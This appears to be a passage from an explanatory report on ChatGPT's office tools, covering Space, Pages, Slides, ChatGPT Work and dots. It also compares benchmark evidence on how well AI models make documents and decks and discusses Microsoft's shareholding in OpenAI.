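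OpenAI lists the export formats but doesn't say what a deck loses in each one. The table therefore combines OpenAI's documentation with inferences from how the file formats work. Those inferences are marked "probably" or "may".

| | New file from ChatGPT Work | Add-in in an open deck | ChatGPT Slides, then export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Follows a reference deck or saved template, but may only imitate it | Stays in the deck, though new slides may not match it perfectly | Can guide the deck; may not survive export as a working slide master |
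| Fonts | May change on a computer that lacks them | Existing slides probably keep theirs | May change between the browser, the desktop app and the exported file |
| Charts | Simple ones can stay live; complex ones may become drawings | Existing charts probably stay live; advanced edits may not work | Editable in ChatGPT; may lose their data on export |
| Animations | Probably none in a new deck | Probably survive on slides that ChatGPT leaves alone | OpenAI does not list them as a feature; a PDF has none |

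A PPTX file usually stores a font's name and not the font itself. If the computer that opens the file doesn't have the font, PowerPoint substitutes another, and wider letters can push a title onto a second line, even if the model checked every slide. This is a particular risk with ChatGPT Slides. Digital Matters reports that the web version offers the fonts available in the browser, while the desktop app can also use those installed on the computer, so a company's own font may be available in only one of them.

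Charts are the most important thing to check in a deck that someone will update later. A PowerPoint chart contains its workbook, but an editable chart in Google Slides normally depends on a separate Google Sheets file. A converter has to rebuild that link or replace the chart with a picture. A PDF contains only a drawing of the chart.

The manager can test an exported PowerPoint deck in a few minutes. If the command to edit the chart's data opens a sheet with the three regional figures, the chart is still editable. If a new heading font in the slide master changes all three titles, the titles still follow the template. The manager can also open the deck on a colleague's computer to check whether the titles still fit on one line.

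## What does the office suite in ChatGPT contain?

By early December 2026, ChatGPT had a shared workspace (Space), a document editor (Pages), a slide editor (ChatGPT Slides) and an agent that produces finished office files (ChatGPT Work). An add-in also put ChatGPT inside Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. OpenAI had promised a shared spreadsheet editor, Sheets, but there is no sign that the company had released it. Users still relied on other companies for email and calendars.

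### From Canvas to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI added these parts over about two years, starting with tools for individual users. Canvas, released in October 2024, opened a document beside the chat, where a user could edit the text by hand or select a paragraph and ask ChatGPT to rewrite it. In July 2025, about eight months before buying NextSlide, OpenAI released an agent in ChatGPT that could browse the web, run code and deliver its results as an editable slide deck or spreadsheet.

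In October 2025 OpenAI let users invite other people into a project, a folder in ChatGPT for chats, files and instructions on one subject. Free users could share 5 files with 5 people, Plus and Go subscribers 25 files with 10, and Pro subscribers 40 files with 100, according to Digital Trends. Colleagues in a shared project could use the same material in their chats, but they could not edit a document together as they can in an office suite. In April 2026 OpenAI gave companies agents that a whole team could use for jobs such as preparing reports (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026).

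OpenAI also released a ChatGPT add-in for programs that office workers already used. It worked in Excel first, and a beta for PowerPoint followed in May 2026.

ChatGPT Work launched on July 9. A user describes a result, such as a report or a deck, and the agent gathers material from files and connected apps to produce it. OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT Work*, quotes Nathan Bolt, head of digital products at Virgin Atlantic, as saying the agent cut a competitor analysis from weeks to hours. Because OpenAI chose that customer, the quotation shows the kind of job the agent is for but is little evidence of typical results.

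From late August, the agent could start a scheduled task when a Gmail message arrived, someone posted in a Slack channel or a programmer updated a proposed code change on GitHub, according to OpenAI. The agent could also work on some websites that require a login. Business plan customers could now work with colleagues to edit websites made in ChatGPT, called Sites, OpenAI said in its release notes for *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

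OpenAI added two more pieces of a suite in September. On September 9, it let users of the company plans share files and folders from Library, the part of ChatGPT that stored their files. The next day, it added Box, Dropbox and Microsoft's SharePoint to Library.

The add-in began working in Word on September 17 for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). It can draft from notes, summarise a document, revise selected text and adjust headings. A company's Microsoft 365 administrator has to allow the add-in, and its ChatGPT administrator can switch Word access off.

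### Space, Pages and Slides

OpenAI launched Space on September 29 at DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco. Space replaced Library for everyone who had access. A user creates a space for a piece of work, adds pages and files, and shares it with other people. InternetUA's *OpenAI запускає власний офісний пакет ChatGPT* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI launches its own ChatGPT office suite") reports that Altman told the audience that pages and files sit together in Space as they would on a drive, but that spaces "feel alive". Projects remained separate, so a team that already kept its chats and instructions in a project now had two places to look for its work.

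Pages is the document editor. *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) lists what a page can hold: text, images, charts, tables, files and interactive tools. A user can turn an existing conversation into a page, start from a template or begin writing in Space. Interactive content, such as the study guides mentioned in TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026), makes a page more like a small website than a Word document.

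Space also stores notes from a Meetings plugin, which OpenAI launched in beta on the same day. The plugin listens to a meeting and produces a summary with action items. OpenAI says it deletes the audio once the notes are ready. This protects participants' privacy, but nobody can replay the meeting to check a disputed point in the summary.

OpenAI announced the slide editor at DevDay too, but a spokesperson said it would take some weeks to reach users. The rollout began on October 16, and OpenAI publicised it on X three days later. *ChatGPT Slides is finally here* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that people can start a deck from a conversation, files, an outline or a built-in template. They can then edit it together in real time, leave comments and ask ChatGPT to revise the deck in response.

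Slides is less well integrated into Space than Pages is. Barlow (2026), in *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI's answer to Google Docs*, liked the workspace until he had to go back to the chat to make a presentation. OpenAI also instructs users to ask ChatGPT Work to create a presentation in Space. In PowerPoint or Google Slides, a user would open a new file.

### Has OpenAI released Sheets?

ChatGPT probably doesn't have a spreadsheet editor yet. At DevDay, OpenAI said shared spreadsheets were coming soon. Its ChatGPT release notes for October don't mention Sheets, although they include much smaller changes, such as a new payment method in Vietnam. In late November, *ChatGPT Space Rolls Out to Plus Users Worldwide* (Barlow and Faisal, 2026) listed the contents of Space as pages, slides, images and uploaded files. That list would almost certainly have included a new spreadsheet editor.

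Until Sheets arrives, a team can ask ChatGPT Work for a spreadsheet file or use the Excel add-in. It can also put a table on a page, but that is a poor substitute for a spreadsheet, which recalculates totals when someone changes a number. OpenAI does not list formulas among the features of Pages. An interactive tool on a page might handle a single calculation, such as the cost of hiring a given number of people, but a finance department needs to build and check its own formulas.

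OpenAI's additions in November and early December mostly gave more people access to existing features. Space and Slides began reaching Plus subscribers on November 20. On December 2, OpenAI extended its personal agents, called dots, to Plus and to more countries, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Faisal reported that the phone app gained a separate tab for dots on November 19.

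Some of the other additions had little to do with office work. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes a wallet that lets a dot pay for shopping once the user approves, and a hub where businesses can manage how they appear in ChatGPT.

### How a team uses it

The sales manager from the earlier example could use Space to follow up on the decision to fill two sales posts in the West region. (These details are also invented.) The manager turns the conversation about the quarterly note into a page, adds a table of the two vacancies, and invites the regional heads and a recruiter.

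**Editing.** Everyone can edit the page at the same time, each with their own ChatGPT. The recruiter's ChatGPT may draw on the recruiter's past chats and connected apps, which the manager cannot see. OpenAI says sharing a page does not share anyone's private chats or memory, but that everyone who can view the page can see whatever people add to it. If the recruiter asks ChatGPT to fill in the table from email and ChatGPT includes the candidates' salary demands, the regional heads will see them too.

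**Comments.** A comment can be a remark to a colleague or an instruction. For example, the head of West might select the table, write a comment asking for a column of interview dates, and give it to ChatGPT or a dot to carry out.

**Permissions.** When OpenAI introduced sharing in Library, owners could invite people as viewers or editors, open a file to the whole company, and change or remove access later. Space replaced Library and probably works much the same way. Under Library's rules, files that someone uploads to a colleague's shared folder belong to the folder's owner, so an uploader who loses access to the folder also loses access to those files. An administrator who turns off Library sharing blocks new invitations but leaves existing ones in force, according to OpenAI.

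A **dot** is an agent that keeps working between conversations and has its own computer in the cloud. Its owner gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. The manager's dot could watch the Slack channel where the recruiter posts news and update the table when a candidate accepts. Altman described a similar use at DevDay, in which a user tells a page to check a team's channel and revise itself. Keverenge noted that the automatic "Keep updated" feature was missing at launch, but by November 24 Barlow was reporting that some pages could update themselves.

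If the dot misreads a message and enters the wrong start date on the shared page, the regional heads may plan around that date because they assume a colleague entered it. OpenAI does not say in its launch notes whether people can tell a dot's edits from a person's.

**Team tasks.** Enterprise customers can set up a recurring job that belongs to a team. OpenAI's example is a weekly project update, with progress, obstacles and next steps, that ChatGPT posts to a Slack channel. Teammates can review the results and revise the instructions together, so the job keeps running when the person who set it up leaves. When someone shares an ordinary scheduled task, each recipient gets an independent copy and has to connect their own apps.

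For a team task, an administrator first sets up the connections to other apps, and the team's owner can then switch them on for everyone. The task can access anything the connected account can, so a company should choose that account carefully. If the account can open confidential personnel files, their contents could end up in a summary for the whole team.

Enterprise employees can also mention ChatGPT outside Space, in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel, and ask it to summarise the discussion or draft a reply. Everyone in the channel sees the answer.

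### Who can use which part?

ChatGPT has a free version and three paid plans for individuals: Go, Plus and Pro, from cheapest to most expensive. The Business, Enterprise and Edu plans are for organisations. Access to the suite depends on the plan and, for some features, the device.

| Part | Plans | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | All plans | Mac and Windows apps; also web and phones, except on Free and Go |
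| Word add-in | Enterprise and Edu, from September 17 | Inside Word |
| Space and Pages | Pro, Business and Enterprise, from September 29; Plus, from November 20 | Web and desktop app; at launch, phones could only find, read and share pages |
| ChatGPT Slides | Pro, Business and Enterprise, from October 16; Plus, from November 20 | Web and desktop app |
| Dots | Pro and Business Premium, from September 29; Plus, Business Standard and Enterprise (by default), by December 2 | Set up on the web or in the desktop app |
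| Meetings plugin | Pro and Business, from September 29 (beta) | Mac app |
| Team tasks | Enterprise, from September 29 | OpenAI names none |

Plus subscribers had no access to Slides at launch. Gangwar found this unsurprising, because Slides is part of Space, which Plus did not include either. Plus subscribers waited seven weeks for Space and five for Slides. The November rollout to them was gradual and covered only those aged 18 or over, TechRepublic reported. Faisal called Plus OpenAI's biggest paid audience, so this rollout probably widened the suite's reach more than any other change.

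Free and Go users still have no access to Space. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and most of them presumably don't pay. This makes Space less useful for working with outsiders, such as clients or freelancers, who may not have the right plan.

Enterprise customers got Space on September 29, but employees could not share the workspace until their company opted into a preview of sharing. At launch, dots were off by default for Enterprise and unavailable to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI lifted both restrictions on dots by December 2.

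### Function by function

Microsoft has had decades to fill the gaps in Microsoft 365, so a new product was likely to have fewer features. The comparison below covers what each company provides, not how well it works, and shows ChatGPT as of early December 2026.

| Function | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Pages, with shared editing and interactive content | Word |
| Presentations | ChatGPT Slides, with shared editing and export to PowerPoint | PowerPoint |
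| Spreadsheets | No shared editor; ChatGPT Work makes files, and the add-in works in Excel | Excel |
| File storage | Space, with links to outside storage services | OneDrive and SharePoint |
| Email | Connects to Gmail, Outlook or iCloud accounts that the user already has | Outlook |
| Calendar | Can check and update an existing iCloud calendar | Outlook |
| Chat and meetings | Comments in Space, notes from meetings, replies in Slack and Microsoft Teams | Teams |
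| Offline use | OpenAI lists none for Space; exported files open in other programs | Desktop programs can edit saved files |
| Editing on phones | Not at launch | Word, Excel and PowerPoint apps |
| AI help and recurring jobs | ChatGPT, dots, scheduled tasks and team tasks | Microsoft 365 Copilot and its agents |

ChatGPT comes closest to Microsoft 365 in documents and presentations, where several people can now write, comment and revise without leaving ChatGPT. The two products' basic functions are similar there, but Microsoft's are much more extensive. For example, Word has tracked changes, footnotes and mail merge, none of which OpenAI mentions in its launch notes for Pages.

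The suite has no spreadsheet editor, which is the largest gap among its core programs. Companies usually keep budgets, forecasts and price lists in spreadsheets, and the charts in their documents and decks often depend on them. ChatGPT can work on a spreadsheet through its Excel add-in, but the team then needs a Microsoft licence.

For email and calendars, ChatGPT connects to accounts run by other companies. OpenAI added iCloud Mail and Calendar on October 27, so a user can ask ChatGPT to find a message or move an appointment. Relying on other companies' accounts saves OpenAI the work of running mail servers and filtering spam, but a company that moved all its documents into Space would still need Outlook, Gmail or something similar. Google and Microsoft also keep control of access, because ChatGPT can open only what the user's existing permissions in their services allow.

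Offline use may be the hardest missing feature to add. OpenAI could in principle let Pages store a copy of a page on a laptop and send the changes later, as Google Docs does. The AI features would still need a connection because ChatGPT's models run in data centres, so an offline user could at best type into a page by hand. Microsoft's Copilot also needs a connection for most of its work, but Word and PowerPoint remain fully usable offline.

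### Does it deserve the name?

ChatGPT has the shared files and accounts of an office suite, but only two of the three core programs. The suite will be complete if OpenAI releases Sheets. Email, calendars and offline editing are extras, though many companies would want them before giving up Microsoft 365.

ChatGPT doesn't yet have a complete office suite, because an office suite lets people open a file and change it themselves, and for spreadsheets ChatGPT still sends them to another company's program. One could argue that it already qualifies, since ChatGPT Work produces spreadsheets as well as documents and decks. Google's suite was also incomplete in 2006, when it offered online documents and spreadsheets but no presentations. It was useful to many people even before Google added presentations about a year later.

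The label "office suite" comes from journalists. InternetUA used it in a headline, but the article says more cautiously that the new features closely resemble one. OpenAI described ChatGPT more vaguely and ambitiously as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate", and presented Pages as a new type of document for people and agents to work on together. This wording plays down the comparison with Word and PowerPoint, which suits OpenAI because its editors have fewer functions. It also reflects a real difference in design, since people can assign a comment to an agent as easily as to a colleague.

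"Office suite" is still the more useful term for a buyer because it makes the gaps easy to see. A buyer who hears ChatGPT called a "shared surface" has no particular reason to ask whether it includes spreadsheets.

### Did NextSlide's team build ChatGPT Slides?

No public evidence shows that NextSlide contributed to ChatGPT's slide editor. OpenAI didn't name any developers when it released the editor, Gangwar's report on the launch doesn't mention NextSlide, and Beshry didn't name any feature in his August post.

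There is fairly good circumstantial evidence that NextSlide contributed to ChatGPT Slides. The editor does much the same job as NextSlide's software did, and NextSlide's team joined in March, early enough to have worked on it. It would be odd for OpenAI to buy a presentation startup and release a presentation editor later that year without involving the startup.

The similarity between the products is only weak evidence, because many AI presentation tools turn a prompt or a document into editable slides. OpenAI also had other people who knew how to build such a tool, as its agent had been producing decks since July 2025. The NextSlide team could have worked instead on the PowerPoint add-in or on deck creation in ChatGPT Work, both released after March. Much of what is new in ChatGPT Slides concerns shared editing, comments and permissions. Pages needs these too, so OpenAI may well have built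 them once for all of Space, with a much larger group of engineers.

Some of NextSlide's people therefore probably worked on presentations in ChatGPT, and quite possibly on Slides. It would take a statement from OpenAI or someone on the team to establish that they built Slides, or that it is NextSlide's product under a new name.

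## How good are the documents and slides that AI makes?

Professionals now usually rate office files made by the best AI models at least as highly as another professional's work when the task is clearly defined. The models do much worse when the facts are scattered across many emails and documents, and a good-looking deck can still contain wrong figures. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of AI models and agents, not of ChatGPT's own editors. ChatGPT Slides may do better or worse than its underlying model in a test, because OpenAI can add its own instructions, templates and checks.

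### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's main test of office work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An average task takes a professional about seven hours, and the result might be a slide deck, a spreadsheet, a report or a video.

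For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the results. A grader read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a model. This took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Graders could sometimes have recognized a model's work, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

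A win means the grader preferred the model's work to the professional's, and a tie means the grader found them equally good. OpenAI's headline score adds wins and ties together, so a score of 50% does not mean the model and the professionals are equal. For example, a model that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40 is as good as the professionals, but its score is 60%.

The best model in the 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Graders therefore preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons. OpenAI did not report wins and ties separately, so it is unclear how often graders preferred GPT-5.5's work and how often they rated the two equal.

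When OpenAI released its next models in July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave scores on a variant called GDPval-AA instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs OpenAI's tasks itself and has an AI judge compare the results. It converts the judge's choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points above GPT-5.5, so the judge should prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about four times out of five. In the newest table, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15. Because the ratings only compare models with each other, they can't show how any model compares with a professional.

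### What the graders disliked

Graders in the 2025 study also explained their choices. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, including slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

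GPT-5's slides were especially bad. OpenAI found severe formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. The researchers then told the model to convert its files to images and look at them before finishing, much as OpenAI's *slides* skill now requires. The model went from inspecting its work in 15% of tasks to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with severe errors fell to 64%. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and OpenAI has not published a newer figure.

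Some of the work that lost a comparison was still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a set of GPT-5's losing files. The experts called about 3% catastrophic and another 26% unfit for use. The catastrophic category included insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. The largest group was acceptable but weaker than the professional's version. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

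The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. The researchers tried cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Results from a brief request such as "make a deck for Thursday" are therefore likely to be worse than the headline score suggests.

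### Paid freelance projects

Models score much lower on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 240 projects, most of them samples of freelancers' past work. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and has to deliver everything the client asked for.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The agent succeeds only if its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

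GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the freelance projects but had a win rate of 39% on GDPval. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of work. The freelance projects include architecture, game development, animation and audio production, and many of the failures were of kinds that wouldn't occur in a quarterly report. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and in other projects a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents' few successes included report writing and interactive charts, which are much closer to office work.

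The Remote Labor Index's projects are also larger, averaging 28.9 hours against about seven in GDPval, and can fail in more ways. Evaluators found 36% of the agents' deliveries incomplete and 18% affected by corrupted or unusable files. In GDPval, a flawed file can still win if the professional's version is worse, but a freelance client may reject it. GDPval is the better guide for someone who wants a report or a deck from a clear brief, while the Remote Labor Index is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole project.

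### Decks and spreadsheets from messy files

A third test, AA-Briefcase, resembles daily office work more closely than the other two. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks across four simulated projects that each last several weeks, in fields such as product management and corporate strategy. The AI has to produce files such as financial models and board presentations. Its sources include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of them contradict each other.

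Each piece of work gets three scores. The first comes from a checklist of facts, requirements and conclusions that the work should contain, and the model passes or fails each check. The other two compare the work with another model's, one on the quality of the analysis and one on the presentation. Separate scores help reveal files that look polished but are wrong.

When the test launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the most checks, but it passed all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. This standard is strict, since a deck that passes 19 of 20 checks counts as a failure, but the failed check could be an important one, such as the sales total. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

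Models did worse when they had to search more files. The strongest group passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the task instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models often missed a relevant file or delivered nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement. Both commonly made formatting errors and produced wrong or unfinished analysis.

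The models with the best-looking work also checked its appearance most often. Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its files an average of 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. This correlation is weak evidence that checking improves the work, because the better models may be better at everything. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5 is stronger evidence, because the same model made fewer errors when instructed to look.

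The table gives Anthropic's November figures for four models on both tests.

| Model | Remote Labor Index, projects completed | AA-Briefcase, checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index as its predecessor, but its score on office files rose by less than five points. The gain on freelance projects is therefore weak evidence that it makes better decks and spreadsheets. The share of office tasks completed without mistakes has probably risen since June, but a model that fails a third of the checks must still make mistakes on most tasks.

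Newer models do not always make better-looking files. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on accuracy and analysis in AA-Briefcase but scored lower on presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models. Model ML, a software vendor, found the opposite in its own test of PowerPoint creation, where GPT-6 Astra got higher visual scores. The two companies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. A single ranking is not enough to base the choice of a model for slides on.

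### Editing a deck that already exists

Much office work consists of updating existing decks, such as last quarter's. An agent editing a deck can damage what is already there, a risk it doesn't face when making a new one. It has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone.

*PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 real decks and more than 1,300 edits to them, covering text, charts, animations and slide masters. Each edit comes with a correct version of the deck and a list of criteria. One AI judge compares the structure of the files to see whether the agent followed the instruction, and another looks at images of the slides. Both are necessary because an agent that replaces a live chart with a picture could pass the image check but fail the structure check, while one that puts the right words on top of the company logo could pass the structure check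 but fail the image check.

The researchers also built an agent, PPTPilot, which plans its edits, carries them out and checks each result. It beat other strong agents by more than 10 percentage points on edits that combined several changes, depended on layout or affected several slides. But all the agents, including PPTPilot, still struggled with long tasks that covered a whole document.

*PPT-Eval* (2026) tests how well agents use the online version of PowerPoint through its screen, as a person would. It has 120 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and agents often completed only part of a task. This result matters less for ChatGPT's own editor, which does not have to click through PowerPoint's menus, than for agents that operate other companies' programs.

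Researchers have tried several ways to keep an edit from damaging the rest of the deck. *EditPPT* (2026) compares systems that write code to control PowerPoint with others that edit the XML inside the file. Its own system gives the model only a fixed set of tools, each for changing a particular kind of object. It also defines in advance what an edit may affect, and checks the result afterwards. A model with free access to the file can make a wider range of edits, with a greater risk of damaging the deck.

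### Can an AI judge a slide?

A deck needs accurate content, a clear design and a coherent order. A judge can check the content against the sources and the design from images of the slides. The judge has to read the whole deck to check its coherence, because slides that are fine alone may contradict each other.

Human graders are slow and expensive, so most tests of slides use AI judges. OpenAI trained one to imitate the GDPval graders, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small mainly because experts often disagree about such work.

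A consistent bias does more harm than random disagreement because it does not average out over hundreds of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues cite research showing that language models recognise and favour their own writing, so an AI judge might overrate work by models from its own family. It might also give a high score to a confident summary that a specialist would recognise as flawed.

Mazeika and colleagues decided against AI judges because evaluating a project took too much skill. They also gave up on detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their human evaluators agreed 94% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. But almost every AI delivery failed in 2025, and evaluators can easily agree on obvious failures such as empty files. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

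The right standard for a slide also depends on the reader. In *The slide who loved me*, Warnock (2026) recalls a business school classmate who boasted of noticing from a metre away when something was one pixel out of place. Such a reader would reject slides that most colleagues would find acceptable.

### Faults that a tidy deck can hide

The invented sales deck from earlier, with its three regions and two vacant posts, shows what a person should look for.

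**Invented figures and claims.** The model's first draft said that vacant posts had held back sales in the West region, which was not in the note. A checklist that covers only the required facts can miss such an addition. A legal test described alongside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* compares each file with its source documents, and gives no credit to work with a serious fabrication, even if it passes every other check.

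A chart would look just as neat if the model swapped the figures for South and West, and the model may miss the mistake when it checks an image of the chart. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0% on Chartography, a test of reading charts. Comparing the chart's data sheet with the note is safer than relying on the image.

**Broken templates.** OpenAI published an example in which GPT-5.5 lost important parts of the slide master when updating the numbers on a slide from a reference file. GPT-5.6 followed the original more closely, and OpenAI says the newer model can infer a deck's fonts, spacing and recurring patterns. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows an improvement but not how often templates still break.

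An AI redesign can be technically correct but in an unsuitable style. In TechRadar's *I tried Gemini's presentation redesign feature on my son's art lesson*, a reviewer gave Google's Gemini a child's art lesson and got back what the headline calls a "corporate monstrosity". This is one result from a rival product, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether ChatGPT has the same problem.

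Independent hands-on reviews of ChatGPT's own editors are hard to find. Barlow's trial of Space was mostly about the convenience of the workspace and doesn't show whether the slides were good. Reviewers have not yet tested ChatGPT Slides and the PowerPoint add-in on the same decks, so public evidence doesn't show which handles a company template better.

### How much time does it save?

A model can finish a deck in minutes, but someone has to check it, and redo it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total with a simple formula:

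expected time = model's time + checking time + (chance of failure × time to do the task by hand)

The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and checking a model's work took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and failed 61% of the time. If a professional checks every result and redoes the failures, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or 360 minutes per task. That saves 44 minutes, about 11%, although the model worked 90 times as fast as a person. With the older GPT-4o, which failed far more often, the professional would have lost time.

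If ties count as successes and the other times stay the same, GPT-5.5's higher score cuts the expected total to about 175 minutes, less than half of what the professional would need alone. Checking would take more than 60% of that total. Better models would save little more time unless they also made their work easier to check, for example by linking each figure to its source.

These are calculations, not measurements of people at work. The professionals reported their own times, and the formula ignores the harm from a serious mistake that nobody catches. It also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend checking a person's work, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

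Individual accounts suggest larger time savings. According to OpenAI, an employee who automated a weekly business report saved five to ten hours a week, and Warnock writes that AI can help build a consultant-grade deck in days instead of weeks. Both claims are plausible, especially for repeated work, where one careful set-up saves time with each use. But OpenAI has a product to sell, and people are more likely to report their successes than the time they spent repairing a deck.

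The person who makes a deck may also save time by leaving more work for its readers. Suppose the sales manager saves an hour by sending a polished deck with little in it, and six directors each spend 15 minutes working out what it means. Together the directors lose 90 minutes, 30 more than the manager saved. AA-Briefcase scores analysis and presentation separately, so it can detect such a deck, but it does not measure how much of the readers' time the deck wastes.

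### The missing audience

None of these tests tries a deck on its intended audience. A GDPval grader has read the request and the reference files and may study the result for an hour, but a director may see each slide for a minute, with no background, while someone is talking. A slide complete enough to impress the grader could be too crowded for the director to follow.

The tests also leave out most of the work that goes on around making a deck. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client. Neither covers presenters having to defend a figure that a model chose, or teams editing the same slides for six months.

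Researchers could run a better experiment by presenting the same facts to two similar groups of managers, using a professional's deck for one group and an AI-made deck for the other, with the same presenter and time limit. A day later, they could ask each manager what they remembered and what they would decide. For the sales deck, the useful results would be whether the directors understood why West needed two more people and whether they approved the cost.

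## How can OpenAI compete with Microsoft, its own shareholder?

OpenAI can sell a rival to Word and PowerPoint because Microsoft owns only a minority of its shares, and because the two companies' published contract terms do not limit the kinds of software OpenAI may sell. Microsoft can also compete, and may use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032. When a customer leaves Microsoft for ChatGPT, Microsoft recovers some of the lost profit, but probably less than half.

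### What Microsoft owns

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) announced on October 28 that its stake after the reorganisation was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The percentage counts shares that employees and investors are due to receive as well as those they already own.

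Microsoft's 27% stake would entitle it to a large part of any profit OpenAI distributes, but does not give it control. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit the company grew out of, appoints the board.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has probably fallen below 27%. It was about 27% on March 31, 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town about Microsoft's quarterly filing, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* gave the same figure in late April. But OpenAI was issuing new shares in a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, according to the news aggregator Particle News. If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares make up about 14% of the company, and every older holding shrinks by 14%. Microsoft's 27% would become about 23%, unless it bought some of the new shares or the 27% already accounted for them.

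At that valuation, a 27% stake is worth about $230 billion and a 23% stake about $197 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of its promised $13 billion by the end of March.

So far, these are mostly gains on paper. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own accounts, which can make its earnings swing between quarters. Its accounts for the quarter ending in September 2025 implied that OpenAI had lost $11.5 billion, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. In the next quarter, the investment added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income, Windows Central reported, largely because the restructuring gave Microsoft a smaller share of a more valuable company. In the June 2026 quarter, the investment added only about $0.5 billion, as Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion with it and $35.3 billion without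 it.

OpenAI's planned public share sale may provide more exact figures for Microsoft's stake. OpenAI filed for a US stock-market listing on June 8, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). The filing was confidential, but OpenAI must publish a prospectus before it lists, and a US prospectus names the largest shareholders.

### Is Microsoft the biggest investor?

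In its August article on NextSlide, The Next Web described Microsoft as OpenAI's "largest investor" and "largest backer". Microsoft probably owns the largest percentage of OpenAI, but other companies have invested far more cash.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. New shares reduce both stakes in the same proportion, so Microsoft's should still be slightly larger. The Foundation received its stake as OpenAI's nonprofit parent rather than buying it.

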